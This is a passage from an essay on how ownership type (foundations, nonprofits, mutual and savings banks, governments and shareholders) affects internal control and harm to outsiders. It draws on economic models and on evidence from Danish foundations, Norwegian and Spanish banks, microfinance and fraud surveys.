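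The paper has weaknesses. Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge that founders' choices are not random, and they do not claim that foundation ownership is superior. They left out financial companies and utilities, where regulation might affect performance, so the paper offers little evidence about banks or power stations. Several foundations that own companies, including those behind Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, helped to fund the work. Profit is also only indirect evidence about internal control, because a company with a strong product can earn good returns for years despite weak internal auditing.

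Hansmann and Thomsen compared 110 Danish foundation-owned companies with one another rather than with companies under other owners, which suits Fama and Jensen's theory better. They built an index of how strongly each foundation's structure leads its directors to judge the company objectively, as an owner would, and found that companies with higher scores performed better. In an earlier version of the idea, which they called managerial distance, foundations scored higher if their boards were separate from the company's. Since all these companies have the same kind of owner, the result suggests that the arrangement of boards matters in its own right. But it is a correlation, and Hansmann and Thomsen could not tell whether the directors resist managers better or identify more with the founder's wishes. They lean towards the second explanation, which would make the separation of decisions less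 important than Fama and Jensen supposed.

### Who replaces a board that approves everything?

A foundation's board might approve every proposal from the company's chief executive for ten years. When a director retires, the chief executive suggests a friend, and the other directors elect him. The controls are intact on paper, because different people still make and approve the proposals. But minority shareholders cannot vote out the foundation's board, and no bidder can buy out the foundation.

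Fama and Jensen wrote that without takeovers or owners who can remove directors, a board of managers and experts chosen by managers would give donors little protection against collusion. Their remedy was a board of active donors. In a Danish foundation, however, the main donor is usually dead and the directors are paid.

Thomsen reports that foundations with self-elected boards do no worse financially than those whose members outsiders appoint, and if anything do better. This finding is reassuring about the average board, but it doesn't solve the problem of a bad one. Appointment by outsiders can also go wrong. Local authorities directly or indirectly choose most board members of Italy's banking foundations, and local politicians dominate the boards. The banks these foundations own have more bad loans and less core capital than other banks. Dutch companies often set up foundations to keep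 bidders away, and the companies' managers control or at least influence them. One such foundation held 63% of the votes at Ahold, a Dutch retailer that had an accounting scandal. Danish foundations may do better partly because their founders were mostly giving a company away, not trying to protect their own jobs.

One reply is that regulators can replace the board, as the Danish authority can. But a board that approves every proposal shows poor judgement without necessarily breaching the law or the charter. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* describes Denmark's governance code for foundations as a response to worries about how to keep boards vigilant without owners. Boards must follow the code or explain why they have not, though a complacent board can presumably give a weak explanation. Bank supervisors go much further. BaFin, for example, prescribes who must vote on a loan, whatever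 the bank's ownership. Such rules need a capable regulator, and Mersland doubts that many poor countries have one.

Directors also have reputations to protect, and many take pride in the work. Thomsen suggests it may not be a coincidence that foundation ownership is most common in countries with high trust and little corruption. But a director's reputation suffers only if people find out that the board has failed. In Fama and Jensen's account, hostile takeovers expose failed boards, and a foundation-owned company never faces one. Its directors can approve weak controls for decades and, if nothing goes wrong in that time, retire with their reputations intact.

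The remaining check is competition, since a badly supervised company should have higher costs and lose customers. Mersland cites evidence that competition in microfinance led to more efficient lending and lower interest rates. Hansmann explains that this pressure is weaker on an organisation without owners because nobody is entitled to take its capital elsewhere. Such an organisation can survive indefinitely while earning nothing on that capital, and can even grow on a very small return. He thinks American nonprofit savings banks lasted long after deposit insurance had removed the original reason for them. Competition also depends on customers noticing that something is wrong and leaving, and it gives no say to people who were never customers.

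## The case that profit-seeking owners neglect harm to others

If an accident at a power station poisons a town, most of the loss falls on the town, while the owners pay the whole cost of any control that might have prevented it. Their strong interest in profit can then make them the most determined opponents of a control that other people need. This weakens the usual argument for ranking shareholders first, which is that the people who receive the profit also bear the losses that good controls prevent.

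### A $50 million benefit that the owners turn down

Suppose a safety control costs a company $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion accident from 3% to 2%. To society, the control is worth 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year, five times what it costs. But if the company is worth $500 million, its shareholders can lose at most that much. To them, the control is worth 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, so they are $5 million a year better off without it.

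More attentive owners would not help. A large shareholder who would study a bank's loan checks and press the board to improve them has just as much reason to find this control and press the board to drop it, while scattered shareholders might never notice it.

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed what happens when someone who causes harm cannot pay for all of it. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million of assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Such a company chooses its level of care, x, to minimise x + p(x) × y, where p(x) is the chance of an accident and y is the company's assets. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x) × h, where h is the full harm. When y is smaller than h, the company takes too little care, and a company with few enough assets takes none. It may also build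 a plant whose expected harm outweighs the benefits.

Whether the owners would buy the control depends partly on the legal rule. The $5 million figure assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Without the control, the company would then have a 3% chance of losing $500 million, an expected loss of $15 million a year. With the control it would owe nothing, so the owners would spend the $10 million. Shavell found that negligence generally gives companies this stronger incentive, unless their assets are too small. If this company were worth $300 million, its expected loss would be $9 million, and the owners would not buy the control. The incentive also depends on a court being able to tell afterwards that the control was missing, which is easier with a missing valve than with a supervisor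 who signed the safety log without reading it.

### Buyers who cannot judge what they bought

Unlike a plant's neighbours, customers can refuse to buy, but this protects them only if they can tell what they are getting. Hansmann argued in 1980 that nonprofits exist because of what he called contract failure, in which buyers cannot accurately judge what a firm has promised or delivered, so an ordinary contract gives them too little assurance. Oxfam's donors are in this position, as are families who see a nursing home only on short visits. The non-distribution constraint reassures them because nobody can pocket the profit from short-changing them, although they still can't check what they received.

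Directors can take money out of a nonprofit without paying dividends, by overpaying themselves, selling it things at inflated prices or dividing up its assets when it closes. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply to Hansmann, Ellman (1982) says that Hansmann wanted the law to forbid all of these. Ellman, a law professor who had helped to draft California's nonprofit code, objected that Hansmann had lumped donors together with paying customers. In Ellman's view, contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors, but those that serve customers, such as clubs and trade associations, solve a different problem. This seems right about a golf club, whose members can judge the course for themselves, but less convincing about a hospital, where a patient under anaesthetic cannot judge the care.

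### Giving up profit in order to be trusted

Contract failure explains why buyers might prefer a nonprofit, but not why a selfish person would found one. The economists Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) showed in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* that even a selfish founder might do so. In their model, the founder chooses the legal form, customers pay, and then the founder chooses the quality, which no court can verify. A for-profit founder keeps any savings from lower quality as cash, while a nonprofit founder can take them only as perks, such as a better office or longer holidays, and values a dollar of perks at less than a dollar. Under either form, the founder also suffers a non-monetary loss from poor quality, such as a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience.

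Suppose that thinner night staffing would save a nursing home $100,000 a year, and that the founder would give up $70,000 to avoid feeling guilty about it. A for-profit founder gains the full $100,000 and cuts the staff. A nonprofit founder can take the savings only as perks. If a dollar of perks is worth 60 cents in cash to the founder, the gain is equivalent to $60,000, and the founder keeps the staff.

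In general, the for-profit founder raises quality until one more unit costs b to produce, where b is the non-cash loss from leaving it out. The nonprofit founder continues until one more unit costs b/d, where d is the value of a dollar of perks. Since d is less than one, the nonprofit's quality is higher. Customers who foresee this will pay more at the start, which may make up for the founder's lost profit.

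The model also predicts that very profitable businesses will rarely be nonprofits, because there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy perks such as offices and holidays. The promise becomes worthless if the founder can convert the nonprofit into an ordinary company once customers have paid. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law restricted conversions enough to make the promise fairly credible. A profit cap like the one OpenAI adopted is a weaker promise, because investors still gain from every saving until they reach the cap.

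The argument is harder to apply to strangers. People who live beside a chemical plant may buy nothing from it, so their safety gives a founder no commercial reason to choose nonprofit status. If the plant is a nonprofit anyway, perhaps because its founder was public-spirited, the weaker temptation to cut costs should protect the neighbours too, but only if the people in charge mind harming them. If they don't, b is zero, so b/d is also zero and the nonprofit is no safer than the company.

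Glaeser and Shleifer warn that quality a customer cannot prove in court is probably also hard for a researcher to measure, which may be why some comparisons of for-profit and nonprofit hospitals have found little difference.

### Savings that no contract forbids

Another response to the problem is for the government to run the service itself. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when this is better than paying a private contractor, with prisons as their main example. They assume that a contract can specify the basic service but cannot cover everything that might come up. A manager can work on cutting costs, which lowers quality, or on raising quality. Whoever owns the prison decides which changes to allow. They also assume, until later in the paper, that the government wants what is best for the public.

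Suppose that a prison could save $1 million a year by hiring less experienced guards, but the extra violence and escapes would do $600,000 of harm. Society would gain $400,000, which justifies up to $400,000 of the manager's effort in working out the change. A private contractor keeps the whole $1 million, so it would put in up to $1 million of effort, even though society loses if the effort exceeds $400,000. A public manager needs the government's permission and, in the model, bargains with it over the net gain. The manager receives at most half, or $200,000, and so ignores some worthwhile changes.

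In this model, private owners cut costs too much and public managers don't cut them enough. Costs are always lower under private ownership. Quality may be lower too, but it may also be higher, because a contractor who thinks of an improvement can negotiate a higher price for it. Public ownership is clearly better when cost-cutting does nearly as much harm as it saves and either there is little room to improve quality or public managers have nearly as much reason to improve it as contractors do.

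Hart and colleagues' basic model excludes savings that are smaller than the harm they cause, though they mention untrained prison guards as a possible example and say such cases would be easy to analyse. Dropping the safety control is such a case, because it saves $10 million and causes $50 million of expected harm. A contractor would still drop the control if the contract allowed it, while a government that counted the harm would refuse permission. This strengthens the case for public ownership. The model also suits harm to outsiders better than Glaeser and Shleifer's, because its government cares about everyone affected, not only paying customers.

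Competition can remove the problem if customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers. Every fall in quality then lowers the price a private firm can charge, and Hart and colleagues find that its incentives are exactly right. But people who never buy from the firm have no influence on its prices.

### The trustee who gains nothing either way

Just as a trustee of an ownerless bank has no financial reason to prevent its losses, a trustee of an ownerless power company has none to save $10 million on safety. The shareholders gain $5 million a year by refusing the control, so they would approve it only if they valued the town's safety at more than that. The trustee gives up no money by approving it, so even a slight concern for the town could be enough.

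A slight concern for something else could also be enough for the trustee to reject the control. Without the profit motive, the trustee has one less reason to refuse it but no new reason to insist on it, and the $10 million could still pay for higher salaries or a new building. Glaeser and Shleifer observe that hospitals largely cater to their doctors, and that nonprofit status may reassure the doctors that any surplus will go on their pay, perks and research. Nobody can judge a nonprofit's managers by its profits, so their pay and promotion are likely to depend partly on the institution's size and prestige. A new cancer wing adds to both, whereas few people will admire a manager for preventing an accident.

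Nonprofits can also run out of money. If the trustees care only about the survival of an institution worth $500 million, they will value the control at $5 million, as shareholders would. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest filling boards with donors or people who have little use for perks, which should discourage spending on offices and holidays. Such a board would buy the safety control only if its members also cared about the town.

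### Making the owners pay

The alternative to changing the owners is to increase how much they can lose. If the shareholders had to pay the full $5 billion, the control would save them $50 million a year, so they would buy it. It would pay for itself as long as they could lose more than $1 billion. They would also have a reason to check that it was working, which the trustee might not have. Full liability restores much of the usual case for shareholders.

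| Who decides | Financial gain per year from the control, before its $10 million cost | Would they buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who can lose $500 million | $5 million | No |
| Shareholders who must pay for all the harm | $50 million | Yes |
| Fully insured shareholders whose insurer can observe the control | $50 million, through a lower premium | Yes |
| Fully insured shareholders whose insurer cannot observe it | $0 | No |
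| Trustee | $0, but the trustee pays none of the cost | Depends on what else the trustee wants |

Courts could make a parent company or shareholders pay for harm that the company cannot pay for. Shavell thinks this reduces risk to the extent that they have assets to lose and can control what the company does. The law could also allow only companies with enough assets to do dangerous work. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that the best minimum is lower than the possible harm, because a stricter one would exclude some people whose activity is worth more than the harm it is likely to cause. Companies can also put assets beyond the reach of a court.

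Owners who can lose only $500 million have little reason to insure against a $5 billion accident, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. The law can compel them to insure. If the policy covered the whole loss and was priced at the expected loss, the premium would be $150 million without the control and $100 million with it, so the owners would buy the control. If they could not afford even the lower premium, they would have to close the plant. Closing it would be right if the plant was worth less than the harm it was likely to cause, but Shavell points out that compulsory insurance can also exclude people whose activity is worth more than its likely harm.

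This depends on the insurer knowing whether the control exists and works. An insurer that cannot tell will charge the same premium either way, and the owners then lose even the $5 million incentive they had before. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because of this danger. Shavell thinks insurers can check fairly cheaply whether a company has installed a safety device, but may not be able to tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators. Internal controls are often hard to check in the same way as training. An insurer can confirm that a company requires two signatures, but it is harder to confirm that the second signer reads the document.

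Liability is also weakened by the need for victims to sue and win. Even owners who could pay for all the harm would refuse the control if victims had less than a one-in-five chance of recovering their losses, because the expected saving would fall below $10 million. A chance that low seems quite possible for harms that appear years later or have several possible causes.

A regulator can order the company to adopt the control without waiting for an accident or a lawsuit. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares regulation with liability by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit and how much each method costs to run. The first consideration often favours liability, because a regulator may not know which controls are worth having. Under regulation alone, a company that obeys the rules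 also pays nothing for harm from the remaining 2% risk, so it may still run a plant that isn't worth the danger. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone. Criminal penalties are another option, and although they are expensive, a trustee with no money at stake can still fear prison.

Reputation may restrain owners even without the law. Glaeser and Shleifer mention luxury carmakers, which can charge high prices because buyers expect good quality. Diamond sellers rely on certificates, although the main American certifier is a nonprofit, perhaps to reassure buyers that sellers can't easily corrupt it. But a damaged reputation hurts owners by reducing future profits, which are already part of the company's $500 million value. So reputation can discourage small harms that customers notice,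 but it can't make shareholders lose more than $500 million from a $5 billion accident.

### When the government supervises itself

Because a government answers to the public, public ownership might be a remedy when private owners ignore harm to others. Hart and colleagues' argument for public ownership first assumes that officials want what society wants, then considers officials who don't. A corrupt politician may privatise a prison to collect a bribe from the buyer, and a lazy one may fail to supervise contractors. Both are reasons for caution about privatisation. But a politician may also keep a service public to reward supporters with jobs, which is a reason to privatise it.

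Even an honest minister may hesitate over the $10 million control. The cost appears in this year's electricity bills or budget. Over a four-year term, the control has less than a 4% chance of preventing an accident, and if it does, probably nobody will know. Voters would suffer from the accident, but they are unlikely to reward a minister for reducing a risk they never heard about.

An outside regulator could require the control, but regulators have trouble regulating public bodies. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, give several reasons. Public managers rarely have a profit incentive, and they must weigh the rules against other aims, such as keeping the service affordable. A private firm can often pass the cost of safety on to customers if its competitors face the same rules, whereas a public manager needs political support to raise the money. A fine on a public agency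 falls on the public the regulator is trying to protect. Regulators also can't credibly threaten to close a city's only water supplier or the US Navy.

Regulators may also be reluctant to penalise public agencies. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro suggest that regulators may depend on an agency's services or see its managers as fellow public servants, and that public agencies are more likely than firms to have a penalty overturned on appeal. They argue that these political costs matter more than the rewards and penalties a regulator can offer. In their data, government-owned facilities break American environmental laws more often than private ones, which is consistent with the theory. Privatisation is one of the remedies they propose. A private owner would have more reason to save money on safety, but would also lose money when the regulator imposed a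 fine.

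## Evidence on losses the institution itself bears

A bank that skimps on loan checks loses its own money first, so the usual ranking of owners by how well they supervise should hold up better for these losses than for harm to outsiders. If shareholders supervise better than members, governments or trustees do, their banks should lose less to bad loans and fraud than otherwise similar banks.

Hardly anyone has measured this directly. Researchers can seldom see whether the second person to sign a loan read the file, so they mostly compare profits, riskiness or survival, which also depend on other things. Suppose two banks have equally good loan checks, but one lends to homebuyers and earns 0.9% a year on its assets, while the other lends to property developers and earns 1.5%. The second bank looks better run during a boom and much worse run after a property crash, although its checks haven't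 changed.

### Norwegian banks with and without owners

Norway's ownerless savings banks and shareholder-owned commercial banks compete in the same market under the same rules, which makes the comparison between them unusually clean. *Stakeholder rights and economic performance* (Bøhren and Josefsen, 2013) covers all the country's savings banks and its listed commercial banks from 1985 to 2002, with 2,668 yearly observations. The ownerless banks earned an average of 0.88% a year on their assets, against 0.32% for the commercial banks. The hybrid savings banks, which have sold equity certificates to investors, earned 0.41%.

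Most of the gap comes from a banking crisis between 1988 and 1992, when the state took over the three largest commercial banks. In the ten years after the crisis, the difference between ownerless and commercial banks was too small to distinguish from chance once Bøhren and Josefsen adjusted for size and risk. The study is therefore weak evidence that ownerless banks are better, but fairly good evidence against the prediction that they will be clearly worse.

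The commercial banks, which have shareholders, did do better than the ownerless banks after the crisis on two other measures, profit relative to sales and profit relative to the bank's own capital. Their higher return on capital may have little to do with supervision, because their capital averaged only 7.1% of assets, against 9.8% at the ownerless banks. A bank that earns 0.9% on its assets makes a 12.7% return on capital at the first ratio and 9.2% at the second. Holding less capital raises the return on each krone the owners put in, but it leaves the bank with less to absorb losses.

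The median commercial bank was also sixty times as large as the median ownerless one. When Bøhren and Josefsen kept only the larger ownerless banks, these did even better by comparison, so size probably doesn't explain the result. A more serious weakness is that Norwegian investors needed the finance ministry's permission to own more than 10% of a bank. The case for shareholders depends heavily on someone holding a large stake, and this rule kept most stakes small. Bøhren and Josefsen answer that 10% of even the smallest commercial bank was worth 200 million kroner in 2002, ample reason to watch the managers. But a shareholder with 10% needs other people's votes to replace the board.

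Bøhren and Josefsen suspect that competition disciplines banks as owners would. When they controlled for the number of rival banks in each bank's municipalities, the type of bank no longer explained differences in profit over the whole period. But competition had no significant effect on the comparison in the years after the crisis, so their explanation is plausible but not shown to hold in ordinary times. They doubt that supervision explains the result, because the supervisor's job is to prevent failures, which doesn't make a bank profitable. Their argument seems right about profit but less convincing about internal control, because one inspector applied the same principles to every bank, which may have kept loan checks at a similar standard whoever the owners were.

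If competition disciplines ownerless banks, it should also remove the weak ones. In *Social Capital and the Viability of Stakeholder-Oriented Firms*, Ostergaard, Schindele and Vale (2015) followed Norway's 191 ownerless savings banks from 1987 to 2005. Shortly before 1987, deregulation had let outside banks open branches in these banks' towns. By 2005 only 102 were left, another 23 had become hybrids, and larger banks had acquired the rest.

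The best predictor of survival was a bank's starting capital ratio. Moving from the lowest ratio in the sample to the highest reduced the estimated chance of disappearing in 1987 by 41 to 51 percentage points. Local trust and civic engagement also helped banks survive. Ostergaard and colleagues measured these using newspaper subscriptions, door-to-door donations to a yearly television appeal, and a survey question about trust. Moving from the lowest value to the highest reduced the estimated chance of disappearing by 7 to 19 points, depending on the measure, though a more typical difference between two towns reduced it by only 2 or 3 points.

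The importance of capital fits Hansmann's argument that an organisation without owners can survive for a long time on money it already has. It also makes survival a poor test of supervision, because a badly run bank with large reserves may outlast a well-run bank with small ones. Most of the banks that disappeared did not collapse. Only 18 of the 89 exits were rescues during the crisis, and some banks merged or converted to grow.

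Profit is a poor test for a different reason. Ostergaard and colleagues found that savings banks in high-trust areas earned less on their assets because they had narrower interest margins, apparently not because their loans were worse. Comparing profits would have made these banks look worse for treating their customers well. Loan losses are closer to what internal control is supposed to prevent. In 1991, at the worst point of the crisis, savings banks set aside about 2% of their assets to cover bad loans, while commercial banks set aside more than 4%.

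### Safe lending by managers nobody can dismiss

The savings banks may have had these smaller losses because they made safer loans, rather than because they checked their loans more carefully. Loans that borrowers repay gradually, such as mortgages, made up 75% of the savings banks' assets and 49% of the commercial banks'. In an earlier study of the same banks, *Do stakeholders matter for corporate governance?*, Bøhren and Josefsen (2007) predicted that ownerless banks would be less risky and less profitable, but only the first prediction held.

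*Mutual Banks and Stock Banks* (Rasmusen, 1988) explains why weak supervision might make a bank in the United States safer. The managers of a mutual bank answer to almost nobody, so they can enjoy good salaries, pleasant offices and jobs for their relatives for as long as the bank survives. The law limits how much they can take, so they gain little from a very profitable year, but they lose all these benefits if the bank fails. They therefore have good reason to avoid risk even if no depositor is watching.

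Shareholders may want the opposite. In Rasmusen's example, for every $100 invested, a safe investment returns $120, a risky one is equally likely to return $80 or $170, and a bad one is equally likely to return $10 or $180. Suppose the bank owes its depositors and staff $110, and the shareholders have put in no money of their own and cannot be made to pay for losses.

| Investment | Average return on $100 | Average amount left for shareholders | Chance that the bank cannot pay |
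|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $120 | $10 | None |
| Risky | $125 | $30 | 50% |
| Bad | $95 | $35 | 50% |

The shareholders do best with the bad investment, although it loses money on average, because the depositors bear the loss when it fails. If the shareholders had put in enough capital to cover every loss, they would instead choose the risky investment, which has the highest average return. The mutual's managers would choose the safe investment in either case.

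Bank failures in the early 1930s are consistent with the prediction about safety. By Rasmusen's figures, about 9,100 American commercial banks failed from 1930 to 1933, compared with only ten of the several hundred mutual savings banks. In 1933 alone, 27.7% of commercial banks failed, compared with 0.8% of savings and loan associations, most of which were also mutuals. However, many savings and loans had frozen their deposits and did not formally fail until later in the decade.

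Savings and loan depositors could vote for the managers, but depositors in the other kind of mutual, the mutual savings bank, could not. In Hansmann's terms, the savings banks therefore had no owners, yet they failed less often than the savings and loans. But the votes may have given savings and loan members little power. In 1958 a member of one association asked for a list of the other members shortly before the annual meeting. The managers refused and paid out his deposit. He sued and lost.

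Geography may account for some of the savings banks' safety. Only 17 states allowed them, and nearly all were in the northeast, where commercial banks had also been safer, at least before the Civil War. Some states also restricted what savings banks could invest in. New York at first limited them mainly to government debt and deposits in commercial banks. But Maryland had no such restriction, and the Savings Bank of Baltimore still invested conservatively.

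A manager can be cautious and still be poorly controlled. Rasmusen expected mutuals to cost more to run than shareholder-owned banks, because nobody stops their managers from hiring incompetent relatives or lending to friends. The same incentives could therefore make a bank's lending safe and its administration wasteful. An auditor would want to prevent both waste and bad loans, but only bad loans are likely to cause the bank to fail and so appear in the statistics on failures.

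Comparing the same institution under two kinds of owner would give better evidence. Bøhren and Josefsen cite a 1997 study by Esty, which found that American savings and loan associations took more risk after converting from depositor to shareholder ownership. This rules out explanations such as location, but managers who already plan to expand may be the ones who seek conversion. For Britain, Mersland and Strøm's *Performance and corporate governance in microfinance institutions* (2007) cites a 1998 study by Valnek in which building societies, which are customer-owned mortgage lenders, outperformed shareholder-owned retail banks. Valnek's study doesn't follow the same lenders through a change of owner, so differences between the two kinds of business could explain part of the result.

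### Politicians in the place of owners

Spain's savings banks, the cajas, should be the strongest case against institutions without owners. They had no shareholders, and local and regional governments appointed a substantial proportion of their board members. Many of the other members, who formally represented depositors, employees or founders, also had political connections. The cajas had grown to half of the Spanish financial system (Santos, 2014). After the property market crashed, other banks or the state had to take over many of them from 2009 onward (LSE, *Addressing a significant 'hidden' factor behind Spain's failed banks*, 2017). Only three of the large commercial banks were absorbed by others.

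Cuñat and Garicano (2010), in *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?*, compared cajas with one another to test whether politicians had taken control in the absence of owners and then lent recklessly. In 2007, loans to property developers and builders ranged from 13% to 44% of a caja's lending, and by July 2009 the share of loans that borrowers were failing to repay ranged from 1.75% to 7.4%. Neither the formal rules for appointing each board nor the number of board members with party ties clearly explained the bad loans.

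The chairman's background explained much more. The share of bad loans was about one percentage point higher at cajas whose chairmen had no banking experience, and also at those whose chairmen had no postgraduate education. It was about 0.8 points higher where the chairman had previously held elected office. These are large differences when the typical share was 4% or 5%. The cajas with less qualified chairmen had also earned lower returns before the crash, so they were not simply taking bigger risks for bigger rewards.

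Politics may therefore have done its damage through the choice of chairman rather than the number of politicians on the board. The two are hard to separate, since a politicised board is presumably more likely to accept an unqualified politician as its chairman. The evidence is also thin. Cuñat and Garicano had lending data for only about thirty cajas. They left out Caja Castilla-La Mancha, which the Bank of Spain had taken over and whose bad loans had reached 17.3%, because they thought the central bank's accounting made its figures incomparable. When they put it back, the effect of giving politicians the seats meant for other groups became strongly negative, and the effect of postgraduate education was no longer significant.

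Comparing cajas with one another can't show whether shareholders would have done better, and the results of comparisons with commercial banks depend on the period studied. Bøhren and Josefsen cite a study of Spanish banks, covering roughly the same years as their own, that found cajas earned slightly more on their assets than commercial banks, 1.28% against 1.13%. After the crisis, García-Cestona and Sagarra (2014), in *Good and Bad Banks?*, found that commercial banks were generally more profitable. The boom had hidden the flaws in how the cajas were run. Santos points out that very few borrowers were behind on their payments between about 1998 and 2007, when the banks were making the loans that later failed.

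Good results are weak evidence of good internal control while asset prices are rising. A bank with poor loan checks can post good results until prices fall, because weak borrowers can repay by selling their assets or borrowing more against them. Someone who read the loan files in 2005 could perhaps have seen the trouble coming, but probably not from the annual accounts alone.

### Checks that matter more without an owner

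Microfinance allows a test of the advice to turn nonprofit lenders into companies. Mersland and Strøm (2008), in *Performance and governance in microfinance institutions*, used rating agency reports to study 278 lenders in 60 countries between 1998 and 2007. About 29% were shareholder-owned and 58% were nonprofits. Shareholder ownership made no significant difference to return on assets, operating costs, or how far a lender's income covered its expenses. Loan size and the number of borrowers did not differ significantly either, so the nonprofits did not seem to be sacrificing financial performance for better reach among the poor.

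Internal auditing had a clearer effect. About half the lenders had an internal auditor who reported directly to the board, and these lenders covered more of their costs from their own income. Shareholder-owned lenders were more likely to have such an auditor, as the case for owners predicts. But they also had more foreign directors, and Mersland and Strøm found that lenders with foreign directors had higher costs. Shareholders may therefore have brought better controls but lost some of the local knowledge that small loans depend on. If so, comparing overall performance would hide an advantage in supervision.

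The sample covers only lenders that chose to be rated, usually to attract funding, so it probably leaves out the worst-run ones. The ratings tended to describe each board only once, so Mersland and Strøm had to assume that it stayed the same for up to four years. A lender that was already doing well may have been able to afford an auditor, so the auditor could be a result of its success as much as a cause.

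Galema, Lensink and Mersland (2011), in *Do Powerful CEOs Determine Microfinance Performance?*, used nearly the same data to study lenders whose chief executive also chairs the board. Under Fama and Jensen's theory, the two jobs should be separate. Among nonprofits, returns were much more volatile when one person held both jobs. The standard deviation of a lender's return on assets over time was about 8 percentage points higher, compared with an average standard deviation of 5 points across all lenders. Among the worst-performing nonprofits, returns were also about 12 points lower when the jobs were combined, while the best performers showed no such effect.

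The other types of lender showed no increase in volatility when one person held both jobs, and on one test their returns were steadier. This suggests that how much a control matters depends partly on who owns the institution. A chief executive who chairs the board may do little harm where investors, members or regulators are watching, but in a nonprofit the board may be the only check. The finding rests on few cases, however, since only about 12% of the lenders combined the jobs. Volatile returns are also only a rough sign of risk-taking, because a crop failure or a currency crisis can produce them too.

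### Frauds that nobody finds

Fraud looks like a more direct test of internal control than profit. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about cases they have worked on. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from January 2024 to September 2025. The median loss was $69,000 at nonprofits, $110,000 at government bodies, $120,000 at private companies and $140,000 at publicly traded companies.

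These figures measure the size of a typical known fraud, not how often fraud happens, so their near reversal of the usual ranking may not hold for total losses. A nonprofit that suffers five frauds of $69,000 loses more than a company that suffers one of $140,000. The figures also change a good deal over time. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), nonprofits had a median loss of $76,000 and each of the other types had a median of $150,000. Governments are unlikely to have improved their controls enough in two years to cut the typical fraud by more than a quarter, so a different mix of cases seems a better explanation.

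Nonprofits may also have less money available to steal. Staff size doesn't obviously explain their lower losses, because organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group. But a charity and a building firm with fifty employees each may handle very different sums, and the headline figures don't compare organisations with similar budgets.

The amount of fraud on record depends on both how much people commit and how much of it anyone discovers. Good controls reduce fraud but increase the share that is discovered, so they can increase recorded losses even as actual losses fall. Suppose a charity with weak controls suffers ten frauds of $50,000 each and discovers two of them. It loses $500,000 but records only $100,000. A similar charity with a good internal auditor suffers five such frauds and discovers four, so it loses $250,000 and records $200,000.

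Nobody knows how much fraud goes undiscovered. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud at US Public Companies* (2025), known fraud came to just over 1% of revenue, but employees guessed that a typical company lost 3%, directors and audit committee members 2%, and outsiders such as external auditors and regulators 4%. These gaps may mean that a lot of fraud goes unnoticed, or only that people think other companies are worse than their own. In the 2026 survey, a typical fraud had lasted a year before anyone detected it, and 43% of cases were discovered through a tip. An organisation whose staff are afraid to report their colleagues could therefore have very little fraud on record.

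One finding in the survey counts against the theory that owners need no supervision. Frauds by owners and executives had a median loss of $475,000, against $50,000 for frauds by ordinary employees. A sole owner who takes money from the business bears most of the loss himself, but an owner with partners, minority shareholders or lenders can take their money. However, ACFE groups owners with hired executives, so the figure can't show which of them caused more of the losses.

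Examining the controls themselves would be better, for example by counting the weaknesses that outside auditors report. This would reveal a missing second signature before anyone exploited it. But the count would still depend on how hard the auditors looked, so an organisation that paid for a thorough audit could again appear worse than one that paid for a quick one.

### How much of the ranking survives

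The claim that shareholders belong at the top has the least support here when the test is avoiding losses, though it does better on profit. The earlier version of Mersland and Strøm's paper cites a survey of banks in 15 European countries by Iannotta and colleagues, who found privately owned banks more profitable than either mutual or government-owned ones. Yet the mutual banks had lower costs, better loans and less risky assets, and these are much closer to what good internal control should produce than higher profit is. Mutual banks may earn less because they charge customers less, as the savings banks in Norway's high-trust towns did.

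Placing governments low seems easier to defend. The European survey found state banks less profitable, and Cuñat and Garicano cite research by García-Cestona and Surroca in which cajas controlled by public authorities performed worse than those controlled by depositors and employees. But these results partly reflect the banks' aims. The publicly controlled cajas gave priority to regional development, and a bank may knowingly accept a lower return to lend to struggling local firms. The lower return is a failure of control only if the loans broke the bank's own rules or the board did not know about them.

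This evidence does not justify always ranking ownerless institutions last. Norway's ownerless savings banks matched shareholder-owned banks in normal years, and America's mutual savings banks came through the Depression far better than commercial banks or member-owned associations. Spain's cajas also had no owners, however, and many collapsed. The Norwegian savings banks were mostly small and well capitalised, and depositors and employees shared control with local representatives. An ownerless bank seems to depend unusually heavily on who is in charge, because nobody can buy the bank and replace them.

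These studies mostly do not test the theory's central claim, that a single owner with a great deal at stake will supervise well. Norwegian law kept most shareholders' stakes in banks small, and many of the microfinance companies had investors who cared about reaching the poor as well as earning returns. A fair test would compare ownerless banks with banks in which one profit-seeking investor held perhaps a third of the shares, and would examine loan files as well as profits.

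## Evidence on harm to customers and the public

Private equity funds are close to the kind of owner that the case for shareholders calls for. A fund usually buys a whole company, mostly with borrowed money, and can replace the managers at once. The people who run the fund typically receive a fifth of the profit when they sell the company, usually after three to seven years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which such purchases improved management, productivity and workplace safety in other industries. If this kind of owner neglects a control that protects customers, the reason is unlikely to be inattention.

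As with banks, businesses that change owners provide the best test. Private equity firms have bought many US nursing homes and hospitals, and around 2000 utilities sold about half of US nuclear reactors to companies that compete on price. Patients seem to have fared worse after the purchases, but by the available measures the reactors became no more dangerous, and perhaps a little safer.

### Deaths in nursing homes

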